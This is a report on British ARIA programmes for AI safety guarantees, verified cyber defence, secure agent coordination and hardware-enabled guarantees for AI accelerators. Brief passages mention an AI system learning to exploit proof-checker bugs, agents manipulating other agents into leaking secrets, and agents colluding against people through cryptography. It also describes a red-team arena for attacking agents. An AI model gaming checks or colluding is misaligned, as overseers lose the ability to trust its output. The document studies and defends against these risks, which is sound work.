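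When the programme began in mid-2024, its first director, David Dalrymple, usually known as davidad, had a more ambitious goal of showing that advanced AI could help run systems such as electricity grids under mathematical guarantees of safety. According to the revised thesis ARIA published in May 2026, the programme was also meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers", which would let an AI system's decisions take effect only if they came with a proof of safety.

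### The three parts of a guarantee

The original design combines a world model, a safety specification and a proof certificate. The world model is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, including any uncertainty about them. The specification defines which behaviour is acceptable. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the certificate as a quickly checkable argument that a controller operating in the world model meets the specification.

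An AI system can produce both the controller and the certificate. A small program called the checker then tests the certificate and rejects it if any step fails. People don't have to trust the AI, but they still have to trust the checker, the world model and the specification.

Suppose a waterworks asks an AI system to design a controller for a storage tank that overflows above 100 cm. Up to 4 cm of water flows in each minute, and an open drain valve lets out 5 cm. The controller reads the level once a minute and orders the valve open if the level is above 90 cm, or closed otherwise. The valve takes a minute to respond. If *h* is the level, *w* is the inflow, and *v* is 1 when the valve is open and 0 when it is closed, the world model for the next minute is:

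*h*′ = *h* + *w* − 5*v*, where 0 ≤ *w* ≤ 4

*v*′ = 1 if *h* > 90, otherwise 0

The specification is that a tank starting at 50 cm with the valve closed never rises above 100 cm.

A tank at 99 cm with the valve closed meets this limit, but a minute later it could be at 103 cm. The proof therefore has to show that the tank never gets into such a state. One way is to find a barrier function, a formula that separates the states the system can reach from the dangerous ones. The AI system proposes:

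*B*(*h*, *v*) = *h* − 4*v* − 94

*B* is zero or less when the level is at most 94 cm with the valve closed, or at most 98 cm with it open. The checker confirms that the tank starts within these limits, since *B*(50, 0) = −44, and that both limits are below 100 cm. It then confirms that a tank within the limits will still be within them a minute later:

| Valve now | Level now | Highest level next | Valve next | Limit next |
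|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Up to 90 cm | 94 cm | Closed | 94 cm |
| Closed | Above 90, up to 94 cm | 98 cm | Open | 98 cm |
| Open | Up to 90 cm | 89 cm | Closed | 94 cm |
| Open | Above 90, up to 98 cm | 97 cm | Open | 98 cm |

The same reasoning applies to every later minute, so the tank in the model never overflows, however the inflow varies.

If the AI system had proposed 92 instead of 94, the checker would have rejected the certificate. A tank at 90 cm with the valve closed would be within the new limits, but it could reach 94 cm with the valve still closed, and *B* would then be 2. The AI system could use that counterexample to improve its next attempt.

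Finding a certificate is usually much harder than checking one. ARIA is relying on this difference in far more complicated systems, where the certificate may be a neural network that the AI has trained to do the job of *B*.

Many systems also involve chance, so a specification may set a limit on the probability of harm. One kind of certificate for these systems is a supermartingale, a quantity that is never negative and never rises on average. If it starts at 1 and is at least 1,000 in every dangerous state, the probability of ever reaching a dangerous state is at most 1 in 1,000.

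### How the programme changed

The programme originally had three tracks, which ARIA called scaffolding, machine learning and real-world applications. Scaffolding meant the languages and software for writing models and checking certificates.

ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for the machine-learning track, which would have developed AI systems that could use these tools. Applications closed on 1 October 2025 (ARIA, 2025), but the agency cancelled the competition and redirected the money to the tools. Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the skills the track was meant to develop would soon emerge without it. He also thought ARIA would probably have found no bid worth funding.

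ARIA next changed the applications track. It let the existing projects finish but dropped the planned second phase and moved the track's main focus to cyber security. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams were working on the track in April 2025. One of them, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

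ARIA gives two reasons for abandoning the gatekeeper plan, which was meant to demonstrate a safer way of offering powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. The first is that the plan assumed companies might not release high-risk AI openly, which ARIA says AI progress disproved. The second, given in the revised thesis, is that an international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme therefore moved from changing how AI is deployed to using AI to make society's systems harder to attack. This also took it further from AI agreements, because the gatekeeper plan was the part that depended on international consensus.

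The programme's current aim is to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical cyber and cyber-physical systems (those in which software controls physical equipment). Nora Ammann, who helped run the programme from the start, is now its director, and Dalrymple is its technical adviser. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

In August 2026, ARIA listed 22 theory projects, 15 of them active. The active ones include a project at Oxford on certifying AI agents, one at York on verifying systems that involve chance, and one at Birmingham on supermartingale certificates. Several others use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. ARIA wants a common language for combining models of things as different as a pump, a computer program and a neural network.

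Other teams are building the software that agents will use. ARIA's plan includes a database that can require a valid proof before it accepts a change, so that thousands of agents could build on each other's theorems without trusting one another.

### The cybersecurity call

In May 2026, ARIA offered £20 million for verified cyber defence. It planned to give three to six "blue teams" about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build software components and prove their main security properties. An independent "red team" would receive £2 million to £3 million to try to break the components.

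The teams work in eight-week cycles. A blue team spends six weeks building and proving a component, the red team attacks it for a week, and the blue team then reviews the results and chooses its next target. ARIA expects a typical blue team to have two to four people and spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average cycle. Teams keep ownership of their software but must publish their specifications and proofs.

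ARIA's call asks for software components, and its examples of suitable targets include boot and attestation chains, so firmware is within scope. A team could propose to verify the code that signs an AI accelerator's activity reports, provided it could show a realistic route to adoption.

In the longer term, ARIA wants proofs to cover hardware too, extending from source code to the compiled program, then to the instruction set and eventually to the circuit design. The thesis lists processor designs, and firmware checked against hardware models, as possible applications. But none of the call's six sample projects is a chip or a device's firmware. Three concern network security software, one is a proof checker, and two are meant to restrict what AI systems can do. One of the last two would apply CHERI's principle in software by giving each AI agent its own compartment and unforgeable tokens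 for the files and tools it may use.

The call leaves out physical side channels and supply-chain attacks, so it would not test many of the attacks a chip's owner could carry out in a laboratory.

By October, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In a short description, ARIA says success could bring provable security to widely used software and hardware, but it mentions no particular chip or firmware. At the advertised minimum of £2.5 million each, eight projects would use up the entire £20 million budget. ARIA is still accepting proposals, which it reviews every quarter, so it has probably made some smaller grants or increased the budget.

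### What AI-written proofs cost

Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel of 9,300 lines, took about 27 person-years, according to ARIA. That is roughly 340 lines per person per year. CompCert, a verified compiler for C, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. Few companies would pay for such slow work except on small and very sensitive programs.

The best evidence that AI can do better comes from mathematics. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, but it skipped many steps that a computer needs to check it. Over 11 days, dozens of AI agents filled in those steps, writing 13 million lines for the theorem prover Lean. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College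 London had a five-year grant for the same task, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

The agents worked with little human help, but in their first attempts they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded only after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that records which theorems depend on which others and helps agents choose what to prove next.

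A later run was much faster. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced the proof using general tools and a shared database. Anthropic's announcement of the new model, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), gives a time of 30 hours. The run may not have been cheaper, because it used so many more agents.

Anthropic has not priced the original run, but the agents produced about six billion tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, that would cost about $240,000. This is a rough estimate, because the run used a different model and the figure leaves out staff and the text the agents read, which could add a great deal. But even several times that amount would be less than the wages of skilled people for 27 years.

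Mathematicians had already published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but someone verifying new firmware starts without a proof and without knowing whether the firmware is correct. If it contains bugs, the agents are trying to prove something false until somebody fixes them. Developers also keep changing software, and each change may require new proofs.

Direct evidence about software is more mixed. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, in which language models had to write a program for each specification and prove it correct. They succeeded in 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. Today's models would probably do much better, given what they have since proved in Lean. However, each task was far smaller than an operating system.

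Proof work on seL4 still takes years. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that develops seL4's proofs, finished proving that the kernel isolates programs from each other on Arm's 64-bit processors. It had announced the first of the three main proofs for those processors in April 2024. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the project. The dates are weak evidence about cost because they do not show how many people worked on it.

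AI has therefore made it much easier to find a long proof of a well-understood statement, and there is good reason to expect the same for software. Deciding what to prove is a separate problem. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, and Anthropic used a program to confirm that its statement of the theorem matched the one in Lean's main mathematical library. The start-up Axiom Math, whose proofs five leading journals have accepted, has a tool that translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean before proving it, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Somebody has to check the translation, because a mistake could lead the tool to produce a valid proof of the wrong statement.

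The proof checker also has to be more reliable when proofs are easy to produce. An AI system that makes millions of attempts may stumble on a bug that lets a false proof through, or learn to look for one. ARIA therefore includes a verified proof checker among its sample projects.

### Wrong specifications and false models

A valid certificate does not protect against a wrong specification or a false world model. Suppose the drain valve in the water tank is partly blocked and lets out 3 cm a minute instead of 5. With the valve open, the level can now rise by 1 cm a minute, and a tank at 98 cm can overflow within three minutes. The certificate still passes because the checker compares it only with the model, which assumes the valve drains 5 cm a minute.

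The specification is also incomplete because it sets no minimum level. A controller that always kept the drain open would satisfy it but could leave the town without water.

ARIA accepts this objection, acknowledging in its call that a specification may be incomplete, that a threat model may miss real attacks, and that assumptions may fail once a system is in use. Its main answer is the red team, whose members can follow a blue team's work throughout the six weeks of building and may attack what the proof assumes as well as what it covers. ARIA also plans to have infrastructure operators comment on specifications, and publishing them lets outsiders look for mistakes.

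HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme led by Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, provides some evidence for this approach. Formally verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained red-team attacks on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. But a week is a short time to attack a complicated component, and a red team that finds nothing may have missed a flaw.

The revised thesis proposes two further safeguards. First, if AI writes most of the proofs, people can spend their time on the specifications and assumptions, using tools that show them edge cases and hidden assumptions. Second, a monitor can compare a running system with its model. In the water tank's model, the level always falls by at least 1 cm a minute when the valve is open. If a sensor showed the level rising from 92 to 93 cm while the valve was open, the monitor would detect that the model was wrong and could switch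 to a backup controller that shut off the inflow.

This works against a blocked valve, but not necessarily against an owner who alters the sensor so that its readings fit the model. Proofs about firmware have a similar weakness, because they normally assume that memory returns whatever the software stored there. Schreyer's experiments showed how much damage a single flipped bit can do to a CHERI processor. ARIA's red team would probably not find this problem, since the call concentrates on attacks that arrive as data over a network or another connection. ARIA estimates that such attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

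Researchers can improve a physical model by measuring real devices and allowing for a wider range of behaviour. If the tank's designers had assumed that the valve might let out as little as 3 cm a minute, the checker would have rejected the original certificate. But they would first have had to think of a blocked valve or discover one by testing.

An outsider who receives a proof also needs to know that it applies to the system they are inspecting. ARIA lists this as an open problem, along with checking proofs without seeing confidential information. An inspector might have a valid proof about published firmware while the accelerator runs something else. Attestation could link the proof to what the chip is running, but only if the chip's owner has not forged it. ARIA suggests building on existing work in supply-chain security, confidential computing and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone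 prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. However, confidential computing relies on TEEs, which cheap physical attacks can defeat.

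## Scaling Trust: secure agreements between AI agents

ARIA's £49.8 million Scaling Trust programme also deals with how to check a claim without seeing the confidential information behind it, but mostly between businesses and individuals. It aims to let AI agents negotiate for people who do not trust each other, commit to the result and verify that the others have kept to it.

*Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)* (Kleppmann, 2026) gives the example of a manufacturer whose agent finds several possible suppliers, any of which could be a fraud. Today the manufacturer would rely on a certification body or send someone to inspect the factory, which is slow and expensive. Kleppmann, a Cambridge computer scientist with a grant from the programme, hopes that a supplier's agent could instead prove that the supplier made its products by a particular process, without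 revealing commercial secrets.

ARIA's thesis for the programme, revised in February 2026, divides an agent's work into four parts:

1. It finds out what its user wants and what it must keep private.
2. It negotiates shared rules with the other agents.
3. It chooses or designs a protocol, a fixed sequence of messages and checks, that enforces those rules.
4. It reports back to its user with evidence of what happened.

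ARIA expects to focus on negotiation and protocols. It leaves the AI industry to make agents intelligent and loyal to their users, and believes that work on secure coordination can begin even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. In its answers to applicants, ARIA says that Scaling Trust is not an AI safety programme and that proposals too focused on safety will be at a disadvantage.

These problems are hard to separate completely. A protocol can hide the highest price a buyer will pay, but that doesn't help if the seller's agent talks the buyer's agent into revealing it. ARIA therefore also wants research on ways for agents to communicate that resist such manipulation. It acknowledges a further risk that agents skilled in cryptography could use it to collude against people.

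### The three tracks and the Arena

Track 1 is a competition called the Arena. Track 2 funds open-source agents and tools, and Track 3 funds fundamental research. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) offers £200,000 to £2 million for each tooling project. The research money is for small exploratory projects and three research centres, and each centre would receive about £2 million to £3 million. ARIA wants the programme to end with technology at readiness level 7, which means a prototype that works in realistic conditions.

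Under the rules ARIA proposed in early 2026, each agent in the Arena receives a task and a set of security policies, such as keeping its user's data private. It then deals with other agents and earns one score for completing the task and another for respecting the policies. A single score could mislead, according to ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), because an agent that never talks to anyone leaks nothing but is useless, while most current agents complete many tasks but are not secure. ARIA also plans to record what each agent costs to run and how well it handles different challenges.

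Some entrants act as red teams, whose only goal is to make other agents break their security policies. The initial prize pool is £8 million. ARIA plans to set aside £250,000 a quarter for individual challenges and £1 million for the winner of each season. Winners must publish their agents as open source to collect the money.

ARIA originally planned to open the Arena in October 2026, with online challenges first and physical ones later. It now expects the Arena to open in early 2027 as a physical space in Britain, where agents will run organisations in a small economy, operate machines and sell real products. The scoring may change with the new format.

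The Arena should be a good test of whether agents can withstand deception by other agents. It is less likely to test physical attacks on the computers they run on, because under the proposed rules a red team enters its own agent and attacks the others by interacting with them through it.

### Programmable cryptography and secure hardware

ARIA's thesis relies on secure hardware, chiefly TEEs, and on programmable cryptography, a group of techniques for computing with private data or proving facts about it. These techniques include zero-knowledge proofs; homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it; and multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs.

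In one of ARIA's sample challenges, agents gain points for finding the items their private lists have in common, but lose points if any agent learns more than that. ARIA wants to see whether agents discover for themselves that cryptography would help.

Suppose two companies want to know which suppliers they share. Their agents agree on a function *H* that turns each supplier's name into a number in a suitable mathematical group. The first agent chooses a secret number *a* and the second chooses *b*. For a supplier *x* on its list, the first agent sends *H*(*x*)^*a*, and the second raises this to the power *b*. For a supplier *y* on the other list, they do the same in the opposite order. If *x* and *y* are the same supplier, the results match:

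(*H*(*x*)^*a*)^*b* = (*H*(*y*)^*b*)^*a*

If the suppliers differ, the results almost certainly differ too. Neither agent can work out the other's remaining suppliers without solving a problem that mathematicians believe is infeasible for ordinary computers.

This basic version still reveals how many suppliers are on each list, so the agents would have to pad their lists with random values to score full marks. It also cannot stop an agent from lying about its list. A company could add a supplier it has never used to find out whether its rival uses it.

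ARIA says that secure hardware is already practical for similar purposes but offers weaker guarantees than programmable cryptography, which is still impractical for many applications. It suggests using hardware now where little money is at stake, or as one of several layers of defence. For higher stakes, it recommends cryptography if the calculation is small or the parties can accept a large overhead.

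### Proving that data is gone

The thesis gives the example of a borrower who shares their financial history with a lender and wants to know that the lender has deleted it after making a decision. ARIA envisages "verifiable proof" that the lender has kept to the agreed limits.

A lender that has read the history can save a second copy before deleting the first. It can then produce exactly the same evidence of deletion as an honest lender, so no certificate it issues afterwards can prove that it kept no copy. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) identifies hidden copies as the main obstacle to making an AI agent's forgetting credible. A convincing method has to restrict what the lender can do with the data from the beginning.

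With secure hardware, the exchange could go like this:

1. The lender publishes a program that reads a financial history, outputs only "approve" or "refuse", and then erases the history.
2. The lender runs the program in a TEE, which creates a fresh encryption key. The private half of the key never leaves the TEE.
3. The TEE sends the borrower's agent an attestation containing the program's hash and the public half of the key.
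4. The agent checks that the hash belongs to the published program, encrypts the history with the public key and sends it.
5. The program decrypts the history inside the TEE, makes its decision and erases both the history and the private key. The lender may still have the encrypted message, but can no longer read it.

Without direct proof of the erasure, the borrower infers it from the program's code and trusts the TEE to run that code and keep everyone else out. The borrower's agent must therefore check everything the program can output, because a program that also wrote a detailed credit report would give the lender much of the history. A lender that could read the TEE's memory or forge its attestation, as researchers have done with cheap equipment, could keep the data without the borrower noticing.

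Cryptography can avoid the problem by never giving the lender the history at all:

1. The borrower's bank computes a commitment, a short code that fixes the contents of the history without revealing them, and signs it.
2. The lender publishes its rule, for example that the borrower must have earned at least £30,000 in the past year and missed no payments.
3. The borrower's agent applies the rule to its own copy of the history and creates a zero-knowledge proof that the history matches the bank's commitment and satisfies the rule.
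4. The lender checks the proof and the bank's signature. It learns that the borrower qualifies, but not whether they earned £31,000 or £300,000.

The lender has nothing to delete and could not recover the borrower's history by opening up its own computer. The borrower relies on the mathematics and on software that implements it correctly, and the lender has to trust that the bank signed an accurate record. If the lender wanted to keep its rule secret, the two agents could use multi-party computation instead.

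The disadvantage is the amount of computation. Proving that income exceeds a threshold is fairly easy, but proving that a large AI model read ten years of bank statements and reached a particular decision takes far more computation than running the model. Neither half of ARIA's advice would suit such a loan well, since the stakes are too high for today's hardware and the calculation is too large for today's cryptography.

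Sometimes the recipient also needs to examine the information itself. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) considers an inventor who wants to sell an idea. A buyer who has seen the idea can use it without paying, so the inventor reveals nothing. If the idea is worth £1 million and the inventor could earn 20% of that alone, the inventor makes £200,000 and the buyer gets nothing. The paper proposes that both sides send AI agents into a TEE. The buyer's agent can study the idea there, and if the two sides fail to agree, the TEE deletes everything the agent has learned.

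Cryptography alone cannot easily replace the hardware here. *Conditional Recall* points to one-time programs, which run once and then destroy their secrets. But software cannot enforce this by itself, because anyone can copy ordinary software before running it and then run the copy. A one-time program therefore needs a physical part that its user cannot copy or reset.

### Security from physics and biology

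Kleppmann acknowledges that cryptography proves only how one number relates to another. Suppose a sensor in a vaccine shipment signs a temperature reading of 4 °C. The signature may be genuine even if somebody has moved the sensor to a refrigerator and left the vaccines in the sun.

ARIA wants to narrow this gap with what it calls "nature cryptography", which bases trust on physical and biological properties. Some of these security primitives, or basic building blocks, already exist, including quantum cryptography and PUFs, the circuits that derive a key from a chip's tiny imperfections. Others, such as cryptography based on proteins, are at a very early stage.

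Quantum physics could help with deletion. Nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state, so a recipient who gives one up cannot have kept an identical one. ARIA's planning workshop in October 2025 included a talk on "consumable quantum data" by Dar Gilboa of Google Quantum AI. A lender's records, however, are ordinary data, which anyone who reads them can copy.

The call for proposals puts this work in Track 3.2, which has three main topics:

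- ways to authenticate measurements of the physical world;
- physical properties that could serve as roots of trust, such as PUFs and DNA watermarks;
- secure enclaves and tamper-resistant hardware adapted to new uses.

ARIA told an applicant that hardware security research was eligible under Track 3.2. ARIA is interested in using tamper-resistant hardware and possibly in creating new kinds. A team could therefore apply to build a better-protected security chip for AI agents, although the call's example of tamper-resistant hardware is a sensor.

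ARIA has a separate scheme of "opportunity seeds" for ideas with no direct use in coordinating agents. The scheme covers the whole research area, Trust Everything, Everywhere, in which ARIA hopes to base security on DNA as well as digital bits. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA: Trust Everything, Everywhere* describes a call that ran from 22 June to 27 July 2026, with grants of £10,000 to £500,000 for projects of up to three years. ARIA expected to fund around ten. It listed hardware and silicon security among the eligible fields, but excluded commercial products and ideas that fitted squarely within Scaling Trust. One of its sample questions was whether a coating could use disturbed quantum states as unforgeable evidence of a break-in. If such a coating can be made, it might protect a chip.

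### What ARIA has funded

Before choosing its main projects, ARIA funded 14 short studies from December 2025 to February 2026. Three of the people who led these studies now run larger projects. Kleppmann's study was on verifiable supply-chain data, Davide Crapis's was on adversarial games for AI systems, and Samuele Marro's was on how agents could design and enforce contracts. Marro explains in *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* that the study concerned language-model agents that do not trust each other.

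ARIA's list of funded projects from October 2026 differs noticeably from the plan in its call:

| Type of award | Planned | Funded by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling projects | 4–6 | 7 |
| Research centres | 3 | None |
| Smaller research teams | 4–12 | 2 |

The largest award with a published amount is £2.4 million for Kleppmann's Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure, above the call's £2 million limit for a tooling project. Marro's new project, Dovetail, designs protocols automatically. A team at Edinburgh is building an agent that reasons about security, and the RDI Foundation is developing and testing agents that audit cryptographic protocols.

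The digital work also includes TEE sandboxes, restricted environments where agents can run inside a TEE. They presumably use existing commercial processors and, if so, would have those processors' physical weaknesses.

Two of the tooling projects deal with the physical world rather than with protecting a computer from its owner. Amanda Prorok's team at Cambridge is embedding watermarks in robots' movements, apparently so that an observer can check which control policy a robot is following. The company Matta will provide data from autonomous manufacturing for other teams to use.

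The two research teams study AI using cryptography and complexity theory. Their topics include whether confidentiality can be built into AI, and "self-proving" models that learn to give a checkable proof with each answer, an idea similar to the certificates in Safeguarded AI. Neither topic is part of Track 3.2, which covers hardware security.

ARIA has since announced seed grants for eleven projects. *Opportunity seeds* describes them as a first step towards machine verification in the physical world. Six of them concern DNA or biology. Two projects on PUFs are the closest to chip security. One, at Sheffield, uses quantum dots (tiny semiconductor crystals), and the other, at Imperial College London, uses random pools of DNA. Either might eventually help to identify a chip or detect a substitute, but neither would put a tamper-resistant barrier around the processor and its memory. Another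 project, by the company Instruct3D, aims to secure supply chains with information embedded in manufactured parts.

Judging by their titles and ARIA's descriptions, none of the projects in either scheme is building tamper-resistant computing hardware. One likely reason is that ARIA sees other organisations as already developing better TEEs. Its thesis mentions the Ethereum Foundation and the Trustless TEE Initiative as working on stronger guarantees, and Nvidia, Apple and OpenAI on performance.

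ARIA may make more awards. It accepts proposals at any time and reviews them quarterly, but it expects to fund only a few projects this way and may fund none in some quarters. It plans a second full call in mid-2027. It is also still looking for all three research centres, one of which would specialise in cyber-physical security. The maximum grant of £3 million could pay for research on a protective enclosure or a small prototype, but it would cover little of the cost of a new server processor, given that Morello received £37.5 million in public money.

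## What carries over to AI accelerators and AI agreements

An AI server contains several kinds of processor, and CHERI would do a different job in each. The host processor runs the operating system and sends work to the accelerators. Each accelerator has arithmetic cores, along with small control cores that start it and manage its memory. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) report that an Nvidia GPU has 10 to 40 small cores based on RISC-V, and that some of them run a system processor with access to everything in the GPU.

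| Part of the server | What CHERI could protect | Most advanced version |
|---|---|---|
| Host processor | The operating system and the software that assigns jobs | Prototype chip: Morello, never sold |
| Security processor | Signing keys and reports | First chips made: SCI's ICENI microcontroller. A CHERI version of OpenTitan is planned |
| Accelerator's control cores | The accelerator's own firmware | No known design for a data-centre chip |
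| Accelerator's access to shared memory | Other programs' data | FPGA prototype: CapChecker |
| Accelerator's arithmetic cores | Data used by programs on the accelerator | FPGA prototype: CHERI-SIMT |

The control cores matter most to an inspector, because whoever controls their firmware can falsify any record the accelerator keeps of its work. CHERI designs already exist for small RISC-V cores, so adding CHERI to the control cores looks technically feasible. But only the accelerator's manufacturer could do this, and manufacturers have other ways to secure these cores. Petrie and Aarne say the security logic on Nvidia's control cores appears to be formally verified already.

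### Guarding an accelerator's access to memory

Accelerators usually read and write the server's main memory without going through the host processor, so a CHERI host does not check these accesses. An accelerator might overwrite a capability that the host had stored. Morello prevents accelerators from writing valid capabilities, but that alone does not limit which data they can read.

The usual safeguard is an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which controls access in whole pages of 4,096 bytes. If a page holds data from two users, a program working for one of them can read the other's. Cheng, Markettos and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive CHERI Compartmentalization for Heterogeneous Accelerators*, describe a finer barrier called CapChecker, which sits between the accelerator and memory:

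1. Before a task starts, software on the host puts a capability for each of the task's buffers into a table inside CapChecker.
2. When the accelerator asks to read or write memory, CapChecker finds the capability for that task and buffer.
3. It checks the bounds and permissions, and either passes the request on or blocks it and reports an error.
4. When the task ends, the host removes its capabilities from the table.

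CapChecker requires no changes to the accelerator itself. Cheng and colleagues tested it with 19 small accelerators for tasks such as encryption and matrix multiplication. It slowed them by 1.4% on average and added about 15% to the circuit area. One very short task took 30% longer, at 5,020 clock cycles instead of 3,863.

CapChecker can protect every buffer separately if the accelerator's hardware identifies which buffer each request is for. Otherwise, the buffer's number has to be stored in the upper bits of the address, where a faulty program could change it and reach another buffer belonging to the same task.

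CapChecker is not yet suitable for the chips that matter most in an AI agreement. Cheng and colleagues exclude GPUs and Google's TPUs, which manage memory in more complicated ways. In April 2026, *Towards Heterogeneous CHERI Compartmentalization* (Cheng, 2026) still listed dynamic memory management as future work. The design suits accelerators such as Cerebras's better, since their cores leave memory allocation to the host. CapChecker also assumes that the operating system and the driver are trustworthy, but in an inspected data centre both would belong to the owner.

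A related Cambridge project deals with accelerators and other devices that cannot be trusted to handle CHERI's tags. In *All-Caps!*, Stark, Markettos and Moore (2026) replace the tag with a cryptographic code, so a device can store and pass on a capability but cannot forge one. Each code depends on a key, and deleting the key cancels every capability that relies on it, without searching memory for copies. The paper reports that the design works with a full operating system and reaches maximum throughput.

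### Capabilities inside a GPU-style core

Adding CHERI to a GPU's arithmetic cores looked likely to require a lot of extra storage, because a GPU runs thousands of threads at once, each with its own registers. On a 32-bit machine, CHERI expands each register from 32 bits to 65. In the first version of the design that Naylor, Joannou and colleagues built at Cambridge, this increased register storage by 103% (*CHERI-SIMT*, 2026).

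They reduced the increase by exploiting how GPUs run threads. The core runs them in groups of 32 that carry out the same instruction together. If the 32 threads each read a different element of one array, they use different addresses but the same bounds and permissions, so the core can store the bounds and permissions once for the whole group. This cut the increase in register storage to 14%. Naylor and colleagues forecast that the increase would fall to 7% if the compiler kept capabilities to half the registers. That would be less than 3.5% of all the storage on a full GPU.

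The team also cut the extra logic from 32% of the original core to 18%. GPU programs rarely set new bounds, so the 32 threads can share one unit for that job. CHERI increased the running time of 14 test programs by an average of 1.6%, and none of them needed changes. When the team rewrote the programs in Rust for comparison, checking bounds in software added 34%.

Digital Security by Design funded this work through CAPcelerate and another project, Chrompartments. The work removes the main objection to CHERI on GPUs, the size of the registers. But the prototype is a single 32-bit core without caches, running at 180 MHz on an FPGA, while Nvidia's GA100 has 128 far more complex cores. The prototype also lacks the matrix units that perform most of the computation in AI training. Naylor and colleagues expect the relative increase in area to be smaller on a commercial GPU, which is plausible but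 untested. They tested only out-of-bounds accesses and left use-after-free bugs and compartments for later work.

A cloud customer would gain more from this protection than an inspector would, because the owner of an inspected data centre chooses the programs that run there and does not need to exploit bugs in them. An inspector mainly needs a barrier between those programs and the record of what they did. Some of Nvidia's software lets GPU code read and write the memory of the host program that launched it, so a record kept in that memory would be easy to alter.

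### SCI's microcontroller and Google's Kelvin

One publicly funded chip will have both a CHERI processor and an AI accelerator. SCI Semiconductor's chief executive, Haydn Povey, says in UKRI's announcement of the recent hardware awards that the company's next microcontroller will combine Kudu, Microsoft's faster CHERIoT core, with Kelvin, an open-source accelerator from Google. The chip will also support cryptography designed to resist quantum computers.

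Kelvin is meant for AI inside small devices. UKRI gives no speed for SCI's chip, but if the accelerator performed 1,000 operations per clock cycle at 500 MHz, it would do 5 × 10¹¹ a second. Petrie and Aarne put Nvidia's H100 at 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second, which is very roughly 4,000 times as many. The H100 also moves around three terabytes a second to and from its memory, far more than a microcontroller could.

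SCI's chip will therefore not show that CHERI can protect a data-centre accelerator. It could be useful beside one as a small controller that signs reports. Its quantum-resistant signatures would suit an agreement meant to last for decades.

### A proposal for flexible guarantees

The most direct link between British public money and AI agreements is a set of reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing each accelerator in a tamper-protected enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that would monitor the accelerator and could enforce agreed rules.

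David Dalrymple, the first director of Safeguarded AI, developed the original concept. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), lists Dalrymple and Nora Ammann at ARIA and Onni Aarne at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Dalrymple, Ammann, Aarne and James Petrie wrote the first of the three 2025 reports. Petrie and Aarne wrote the second, which is technical, and the third, on treaties (*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, 2025). According to the reports, ARIA commissioned all three, so it presumably paid for them. Commissioning three reports is a much smaller commitment than a programme to build the hardware. The people judging whether the idea is feasible also include those who proposed it.

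In the strongest version of the design, everything entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor. The processor records this traffic and encrypts outgoing data so that only approved devices can read it. It can sign a statement such as "this model was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations" without revealing the exact number or the model. If the parties want enforcement as well as verification, it can stop a job that breaks a rule. Changing the rules would require signatures from an agreed number of parties, such as three of five states. Opening the enclosure would erase the device's keys and could permanently disable the accelerator.

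The main engineering difficulty is the speed of the data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic between an H100 and its own memory would take computing power equal to about 11% of the chip's. They put the figure at 3% for traffic to nearby accelerators and 0.5% for traffic to the rest of the server. They therefore favour putting the guarantee processor in the network controller, which companies can replace without redesigning the accelerator. A processor there would miss traffic between neighbouring accelerators, so a group of accelerators might have to share an enclosure.

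The enclosure is difficult too. It must let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from each chip, and nobody should open it for repairs. IBM and a company called Private Machines sell smaller devices whose enclosures have the top rating under a US security standard. Nobody has publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne think a state probably could.

They wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027. But they estimated that a version built into accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in leading AI development after the manufacturer starts work. A manufacturer that started in December 2026 would reach that point between mid-2030 and late 2034.

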